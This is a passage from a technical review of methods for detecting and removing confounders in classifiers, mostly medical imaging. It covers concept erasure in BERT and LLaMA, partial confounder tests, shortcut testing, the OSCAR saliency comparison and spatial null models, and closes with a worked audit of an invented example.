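Suppose a linear score is one point higher on average for a collapsed lung than for a normal one, whether or not there is a tube. X-rays with tubes would then score 0.77 points higher on average than those without, because more of them show a collapsed lung. LEACE forces the averages for X-rays with and without tubes to be equal. If the score still separates the diagnoses by one point, it must be 0.77 points lower for an X-ray with a tube than for one with the same diagnosis but no tube. Regression on head size caused the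 same kind of reversal in the sex classifiers.

He and colleagues prove in general that if the target and nuisance are associated and the features keep any linear signal about the target, erasure can't equalise the averages both in the whole sample and within each diagnosis. After LEACE, a classifier in their experiments could still detect chest tubes among X-rays with the same diagnosis. The same happened with pairs of attributes in face photographs, for all four image models they tested.

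Their alternative removes the nuisance's covariance with the representation within each diagnosis and leaves the association that comes from the diagnosis itself. This can require removing two directions instead of one. If age affects one combination of features in patients and another in controls, no rotation can merge the two into a single direction, so age is spread over both. With the new eraser, linear classifiers regained most of the accuracy in detecting pneumothorax that they had lost with LEACE, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed close to LEACE's level. The eraser removes all linear leakage within each diagnosis from the data used to fit it, so any that remains on new X-rays must be nonlinear or due to estimation error.

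### Erasing a variable from language models

Erasure can also show whether a network uses a variable. In amnesic probing, researchers erase the variable from one layer, run the rest of the network, and measure how much performance drops. In BERT, which predicts missing words, erasing part of speech with LEACE had little effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Linear probes detect part of speech best in earlier layers, so probe accuracy did not identify the layer where erasure had the largest effect.

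INLP gave a different result again, with the largest effect at layer 6. But it removed almost half of that layer's dimensions, so the damage can't be attributed to the loss of part-of-speech information alone.

*LEACE* then erases part of speech from every layer in turn, fitting a new eraser each time because erasing the variable from one layer changes the features that reach the next. For LLaMA 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model relied heavily on part of speech, and the damage didn't come just from removing that many dimensions. Another eraser, SAL, which ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24, more than the 2.90 for guessing words by their overall frequency. Estimates of how much a network uses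 a variable can thus depend greatly on how cleanly the method removes it.

A language model needs part of speech to predict words, so part of speech isn't a nuisance variable for it. Gender is a nuisance variable when a classifier uses BERT's features of short biographies to predict people's professions. Erasing gender with LEACE lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Among people who truly had a given profession, the typical difference between how often the classifier recognised it in women and in men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But after the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased features, the difference rose to 0.158. The proof by He and colleagues helps explain this. LEACE equalises the average features of women and men overall, but this measure compares them within each profession, and many professions have unequal numbers of women and men.

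These experiments compare probes with interventions but include no saliency maps, so they don't show whether gradients over the words of a text would reveal the same dependencies.

### What the input gradient adds up

Partial back-propagation relies on the fact that a voxel's gradient is a sum of terms, one for each feature in a layer. Rotating the axes of the layer's feature space changes the terms but not their sum. In networks with skip connections, the gradient also includes contributions that pass through those connections. A gradient of 0.3 at the edge of a ventricle could come entirely from disease features, or it could combine 0.1 from disease features with 0.2 from age features, or 0.5 with −0.2.

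If the investigator knows people's ages, the erasure formula suggests a way to divide this sum. Let q be the score's derivatives with respect to the features, and J_v the features' derivatives with respect to voxel v. The part of the voxel's gradient that passes through the erased direction is

(qᵀc) · (cᵀΣ⁻¹J_v) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

For each scan, qᵀc is a single number measuring how much the score changes when the features move along the age pattern. The rest of the expression measures how much the voxel changes a linear estimate of age. Subtracting this part works like partial back-propagation but removes a direction instead of whole features. In the rotated network, qᵀc is zero and the disease map stays intact, whereas testing the features one at a time blanked it out.

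The formula is only arithmetic, and it has the same weakness as LEACE. If the patients are older than the controls, even a feature that encodes only disease covaries with age across the sample. For a network that uses only that feature, qᵀc is not zero, and the formula wrongly attributes part of the disease map to age. Computing c within each diagnosis avoids this unless older patients are also more severely ill. R-MDN has the same limitation.

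## Tests that detect reliance on a distributed nuisance

Splitting a gradient into age and disease parts requires access to the network's internal features. Many people who want to check a classifier have only its scores for a held-out group, along with each person's diagnosis and age. These are enough to test whether the scores vary with age in a way the diagnosis doesn't explain, however widely information about age is spread through the scan or the network. Finding out whether the network's encoding of age causes this variation, or which parts of the image it comes from, requires more data and stronger assumptions.

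### Tests on predictions

If patients are older than controls, the scores of any good classifier correlate with age, even if the classifier detects nothing but the disease. The raw correlation is therefore no evidence of confounding. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, proposes a partial confounder test with the null hypothesis

ŷ ⟂ c | y

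where ŷ is the model's prediction, c the confounder and y the target. It means that among people with the same diagnosis, age and score are independent.

The test compares the real ages with ages shuffled in a way that preserves the age difference between patients and controls, which an ordinary shuffle would destroy. The software first fits a curve that predicts age from diagnosis, then picks pairs of people and swaps their ages at random, with odds that depend on how well the swapped ages fit the curve. Two patients swap ages with even odds. If patients are 6 years older on average and ages within each group have a standard deviation of 10 years, the odds of a swap between a patient aged 60 and a control aged 40 are exp(−20 × 6/100), or about 0.3 to 1. After many swaps, age is as closely related to diagnosis as before, but any further link to the scores is gone. The p-value is the share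 of shuffled datasets in which age explains at least as much of the variance in the scores (R²) as the real ages do.

The test requires neither the scans nor any retraining. In simulations with 1,000 people, it detected a confounder in at least 94% of runs when the confounder contributed about 4% of the variance in the predictions. With 100 people, the confounder had to contribute about 12% for the test to detect it in 75 to 98% of runs. An ordinary partial correlation is simpler, but Spisak shows that even its rank-based version gives too many false alarms when the relationships are slightly curved or the distributions slightly non-normal, as they often are for machine-learning predictions. The new test gave too many false alarms only when the distributions were extremely skewed.

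The full confounder test swaps two of the variables:

ŷ ⟂ y | c

Under this null hypothesis, the scores contain no information about the diagnosis beyond what age provides. A small p-value is therefore desirable here, unlike in the partial test. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* used both tests on models trained with UK Biobank data.

Spisak applied the partial test to a classifier that recognised autism from the brain connectivity of 866 people. The imaging centre explained only 1.9% of the variance in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variance in the predictions. After COMBAT, a common method for harmonising data from different centres, the centre still explained 5% of the variance in the predictions, and the test detected a bias (p = 0.009). Regressing the centre out of the features left no bias that the test could detect (p = 1.0).

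A p-value of 1.0 may reflect a reversed bias rather than complete success. Let the score be a·y + b·c + noise, where the label y and the confounder c have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and a and ρ are positive. The covariance of the score with the confounder is aρ + b in the real data and about aρ in the shuffled data. Because R² ignores the sign, the test can reject only if b is positive or lower than −2aρ, so it misses any reversed bias between −2aρ and 0. Regressing head size out of the voxels gave the sex classifiers b = −aρ, so people with larger heads looked more female than others of their sex. In that case the real R² is close to zero, nearly every shuffled dataset exceeds it, and the p-value is close to 1. The signed correlation between age and score, computed separately for patients and controls, would reveal the reversal.

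Even with the sign, the partial test can mislead in two ways. If older patients are also more severely ill, a network that detects only the disease gives them higher scores and fails the test. A network that uses age only as a correction passes, although its saliency map may still highlight age-related tissue.

Another test of predictions measures performance on data in which the nuisance and the target are unrelated. The null hypothesis is that performance stays the same, and the investigator needs either a matched test set or a second sample. Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *It's easy to fool yourself*, ran such a test by accident. They trained networks to recognise spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, from microscope images of skin cells, and tested each network on one new patient and one new healthy person. The networks did better than chance on every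 pair except the only one in which both people's cells came from the same laboratory. This suggests that the networks partly relied on differences between laboratories, although Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that this one pair could simply be unusual.

In their second case, the nuisance was cell density, which has no fixed place in the image. A network distinguished nerve cells with a mutation linked to motor neurone disease from cells without it, but a simple model that only counted the cells in each image did about as well. Grad-CAM highlighted the empty parts of the images, which was useful because the researchers already suspected cell density. The similar performance removes the reason to think the network had found anything else, though it doesn't prove that the network counted cells.

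### Training models that encode more or less of the nuisance

Tests on predictions can't show whether a network's encoding of age causes its errors to vary with age. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) examine this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* by training versions of a network that encode age to different degrees. Each version has a second output that predicts age from the same internal features used for the diagnosis. During training, they multiply the gradient from the age output by a factor before it reaches the shared layers. A positive factor makes the features more informative about age, and a negative factor makes them less so. They train five networks with each of 25 factors.

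For every network, they then froze the shared layers and trained a new linear predictor of age. A larger average error in years means that the features encode age more weakly. They also measured how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms change with age. The null hypothesis is that these two measures are unrelated across the 125 networks.

For fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, the rank correlation was −0.22 (p = 0.016). It is negative because a larger error means weaker encoding. Patients with the condition were about 3 years older than those without it. Dropping some images to widen this gap to 11 years strengthened the correlation to −0.67. With the gap removed, the correlation was 0.12 and not significant.

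How well a network encoded age was, on its own, almost no guide to how much the network used it. Among networks from which age could be read out with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by about 47% per decade of age after training on the biased data, but by only 1.6% after training on the balanced data. Brown and colleagues also tested the suspicion of Gichoya and colleagues that disease classifiers use race. Networks for detecting an enlarged heart were less fair the more strongly they encoded race (a correlation of 0.47), and some of the fairer networks were just as accurate.

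The result for a skin-disease classifier is harder to interpret. People with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than people with other conditions, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne varied with age. But the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.075), and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut doesn't seem to be the main cause of this variation. Performance may vary because acne looks different in older people. Still, −0.18 is close to the −0.22 they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays, so it would be safer to say that they didn't detect one.

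Shortcut testing evaluates a training method, not a single trained network. It also requires an intervention that varies the strength of the encoding over a wide range, and Brown and colleagues warn that small subgroups make the error rates too noisy. If a network uses age as a correction (a suppressor), weaker encoding should make its errors vary more with age, so the correlation would have the opposite sign from the one a shortcut produces. A network that uses age both as a shortcut and as a correction could therefore show no correlation.

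### OSCAR compares maps from three models

None of these tests locates the nuisance in the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations), which tries to locate it by comparing saliency maps. OSCAR needs three networks: the one under audit, a balanced model for the same target, and a network trained to predict the nuisance.

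For every test image, the method computes a map from each network, divides it into regions, averages the scores in each region, and ranks the regions from most to least important. The median rank of each region across all the images gives the network's profile. Call the profiles A (audited), B (balanced) and N (nuisance predictor), and write r_AN for the correlation between A and N, and so on. OSCAR's main measure is the partial correlation

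(r_AN − r_AB · r_NB) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_NB²))

This is the correlation between the residuals of A and N after a linear regression of each on B. It is positive if the audited network's profile differs from the balanced one in the same way as the nuisance predictor's does. The null hypothesis is that A and N resemble each other only as far as both resemble B. Achara and colleagues shuffle the region labels 10,000 times to get a p-value and resample the test images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval.

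They used sex as the nuisance for three targets: blond hair in celebrity portraits (CelebA), fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays (CheXpert), and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans (ADNI). The biased training sets for the portraits and X-rays each contained 10,000 images, only 50 of which broke the link between sex and the target, such as a blond man among thousands of blond women. In the brain data, nearly all the healthy people were women and nearly all the patients were men. The table also gives the AUC of a linear probe that recovers sex from the last layer's features.

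| Data and network | Partial correlation | Probe, biased model | Probe, balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, ResNet-50 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Portraits, InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scans, 3D ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

Probe results are nearly the same for the biased and balanced models, except for InceptionV3 on X-rays. Yet the biased ResNet-50 for hair colour classified only 21% of people in its worst group correctly, and the balanced networks did much better. Again, how well a model encodes the nuisance is a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

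Adding more methods that detect encoding doesn't solve this. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on features from chest X-ray networks. In simulated data with no shortcut, three of the methods reported one every time. Linear probes missed race where other methods flagged it, but those other methods included the three that gave false positives.

Achara and colleagues also removed the direction that a linear probe used to recover sex, and the predictions barely changed. They infer that the networks' reliance on sex is spread over several directions or over the image. This evidence is weak, because removing a probe's direction can leave much of the variable behind, as it did in the first round of iterative nullspace projection.

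### Local and diffuse shortcuts

Achara and colleagues raised the share of training images that broke the pattern to 10, 20, 30 and then 40% to distinguish a local nuisance from a diffuse one. The partial correlation fell below zero in the portraits and towards zero in the X-rays.

They suggest that facial cues to sex are concentrated in specific areas, such as the lower part of the face. Once the shortcut stops working, the network can avoid those areas, and its profile then differs from the balanced profile in the opposite direction from the nuisance predictor's. In X-rays, the shadow of breast tissue covers much of the image, so the network has no specific area to avoid, and its profile's resemblance to the nuisance predictor's only fades.

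The targets could also explain the difference. Hair is in about the same place in every aligned portrait, but fluid can collect in different parts of the chest. Achara and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the raw correlation r_AN hardly changed in the X-rays as they rebalanced the data, which they interpret as a sign of a diffuse cue. It could equally mean that Grad-CAM produces similar average maps of a chest whatever the target. The pattern isn't entirely consistent either, since InceptionV3 reached a slightly negative value on X-rays. Two datasets without a known true answer aren't enough to establish the rule. Repeating the experiment with planted cues, such as a watermark and a change in overall brightness, would be a fairly easy way to check it.

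An intervention gives better evidence for the local case. OSCAR maps each region's contribution to the partial correlation. Achara and colleagues used these maps to weaken features from regions associated with the shortcut and strengthen those from regions associated with the target. On the portraits, this raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. When they moved the weights to the wrong places, accuracy stayed at 21% on average. On the X-rays, where the nuisance seemed to be diffuse, the original intervention raised accuracy only from 26% to 30%, and with InceptionV3 accuracy fell slightly.

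The contribution map can also mislead. A region's contribution is the product of two standardised remainders, one from A and one from N. The product is positive when both networks rank the region higher than expected from the balanced model, but also when both rank it lower. A bright region, such as the hair in a portrait, may therefore be one that the audited network ranks lower than expected.

### What OSCAR requires

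OSCAR needs a label for the nuisance, so it can't find one that nobody has thought of. It also needs roughly aligned images, because otherwise a region's median rank has no meaning. The reference network depends on balanced training data, but only 1,374 portraits of blond men were available, compared with 2,500 in each of the other groups, so using sex could still help the network somewhat.

The default attribution method is Grad-CAM, which often missed the right structure in brain scans. Achara and colleagues got similar results with LRP on the portraits, but the method affected how stable the results were for two of the four networks. They didn't repeat the brain analysis with another method.

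Ranking is a more basic problem for a nuisance spread across the whole input, because ranks show which regions matter more than others, not how much each one matters. Suppose a network relies only on overall brightness and every region contributes equally. The regions should then tie in both the network's profile and the nuisance predictor's, and any order that appears comes from noise or from the attribution method. The partial correlation could be near zero even though the network relies entirely on the nuisance, so OSCAR can detect a diffuse nuisance only if some regions contribute more than others.

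### Shuffled regions and smooth maps

Shuffling the region labels treats the regions as independent, but neighbouring regions usually have similar scores. Grad-CAM makes this worse because its coarse grid has only 7 × 7 cells for a ResNet-50 and images of 224 × 224 pixels, so dividing the stretched map into 256 regions doesn't produce 256 independent values. With 256 independent regions, a partial correlation of about 0.12 would be significant at the 5% level. With 49, it would have to reach about 0.28, and even the 49 cells aren't independent. The high values in the table are well above either threshold, but the weaker ones after rebalancing may not be, and the distinction between local and diffuse depends on them.

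Researchers who compare brain maps know this problem well. Two smooth maps often correlate by chance, because a broad patch of high values in one can overlap a broad patch in the other. Shuffling breaks up the patches, so shuffled maps correlate less with the other map than unrelated smooth maps would, and chance correlations look significant. A better null distribution comes from random maps that are as smooth as the original.

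The spin test creates null maps by projecting the surface of the brain onto a sphere, rotating it at random, and projecting it back. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025) show in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* that the projection stretches some distances and shrinks others. In their simulations, the test had the intended false positive rate of 5% for maps that were smooth on the sphere, but a higher rate for maps that were smooth on the folded cortex. Discarding the worst 77.5% of rotations brought the rate back to about 5%, though this cutoff may not work elsewhere.

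Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*, use a different method called eigenstrapping. They break a map down into wave patterns on the brain's surface, from coarse to fine, randomly mix patterns of similar wavelength, and add them up again. The new map is as smooth as the old one, but its patches are in different places. For the smoothest simulated maps, which were unrelated on average, the false positive rate was 5.2% with eigenstrapping, 12.3% with the spin test, and 36.3% with BrainSMASH, which shuffles a map and then smooths it again. The lower false positive rate comes with lower sensitivity, because very smooth maps contain few independent observations.

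The choice matters for OSCAR's brain analysis, which used an atlas of 95 regions and found that deep structures were important for recognising sex. *Recommendations for spatial nulls* favours a variant of the spin test for maps already divided into regions, but Koussis and colleagues note that spin tests can't yet handle volumes or structures below the cortex. Eigenstrapping can handle them once each structure has a surface mesh.

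Retraining can provide another null distribution for any kind of image. An investigator could train twenty balanced models, treat each in turn as the audited network, and compute its partial correlation with the nuisance predictor, using another balanced model as the reference. The value for the real audited network should lie well outside the range of these twenty values. This test accounts for smooth maps and for the differences between two trainings of the same network, which the cause-for-concern measure left out.

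### Auditing the patient classifier

The classifier from the beginning, whose patients are older than its controls, makes a good test case. Suppose it has scored 250 patients and 250 controls who weren't in its training data. The patients are 66 on average and the controls 60, with a standard deviation of 10 years in each group. The network is right for 78% of them. Within each group, scores and ages correlate at 0.25, and both are normally distributed. (All these numbers are invented.)

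Age alone, with a cutoff at 63, classifies 62% of people correctly, so the network must use something besides age, and the full confounder test will reject its null hypothesis. The partial test will also reject its null hypothesis, because age explains about 6% of the variance in scores within each group and 500 people are enough to detect that.

Testing the network on an age-matched sample would probably not reveal its reliance on age. The age difference adds 0.15 standard deviations to the gap between patients' and controls' scores, so removing it would lower accuracy only from 78% to about 76%. That drop is too small to detect reliably with 350 matched people, because the standard error is more than 2 points. Yet the network's errors depend heavily on age. It wrongly classifies about 9% of healthy 40-year-olds as patients, and about 39% of healthy 80-year-olds.

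The table gives the conclusion that each combination of the two confounder tests permits.

| Full test | Partial test | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Rejected | The scores contain information about the diagnosis beyond age, but also vary with age among people with the same diagnosis. |
| Rejected | Not rejected | The scores contain information beyond age, with no sign that they rise with age at a given diagnosis. The network may still use age as a correction, or the bias may be reversed. |
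| Not rejected | Rejected | The results are compatible with a network that only estimates age. |
| Not rejected | Not rejected | The sample is too small or the scores contain too little information to decide. |

The invented classifier belongs in the first row. The investigator can test whether severity explains the variation by examining only the controls, who don't have the disease. Their scores also rise with age, so severity can't be the whole explanation. If only the patients' scores rose with age, severity would be a plausible explanation.

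The next step is to retrain the network with stronger and weaker encoding of age. If weaker encoding makes the errors depend less on age, this way of training produces an age shortcut, and correcting the features or balancing the data should help. If the errors depend on age just as much even though the encoding varied widely, something else may be the cause, such as scans of older people being harder to classify. If the partial test had found nothing, a positive result from retraining would mean that the training procedure can produce a shortcut, even if this network shows no sign of one. If both tests were negative, there would be no evidence of a shortcut, though one could still exist.

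For the saliency map, the investigator needs a balanced model trained on people of similar ages and a network that predicts age. OSCAR's published version handles only two-valued nuisances, so the age predictor would have to distinguish, say, people over and under 63. Ageing and the disease both affect the ventricles, so the three profiles may be very similar. Suppose r_AN = 0.98, r_AB = 0.97 and r_NB = 0.96. The partial correlation is then

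(0.98 − 0.97 × 0.96) / √((1 − 0.97²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.72

This apparently strong evidence rests on the 6% of the variance in A and 8% of the variance in N that the balanced profile leaves unexplained, so the investigator should compare it with the values for retrained balanced models. The second table applies once this comparison has been done, and combines its result with the evidence from the predictions.

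| Scores rise with age at a given diagnosis? | Audited map unusually close to the age map? | Permitted conclusion about the saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It isn't a map of the disease. The regions it shares with the age map are candidates for the shortcut, and changing them should change the predictions. |
| Yes | No | It isn't a map of the disease, and it doesn't show where the age information is. Age may be spread too evenly, or may share its tissue with the disease. |
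| No | Yes | The network may use age-related tissue as a correction, so bright regions need not contain information about the disease. |
| No | No | There is no sign of an age shortcut. Bright regions may still be suppressors, and dark regions may still be diseased. |

The problem in the second row is the easiest to overlook, because the map looks normal and passes the test on maps. It shows up only in the scores. An investigator could still locate the disease without a saliency map by training separate classifiers on single brain regions in people matched for age, as Ebel and colleagues did for sex and head size.
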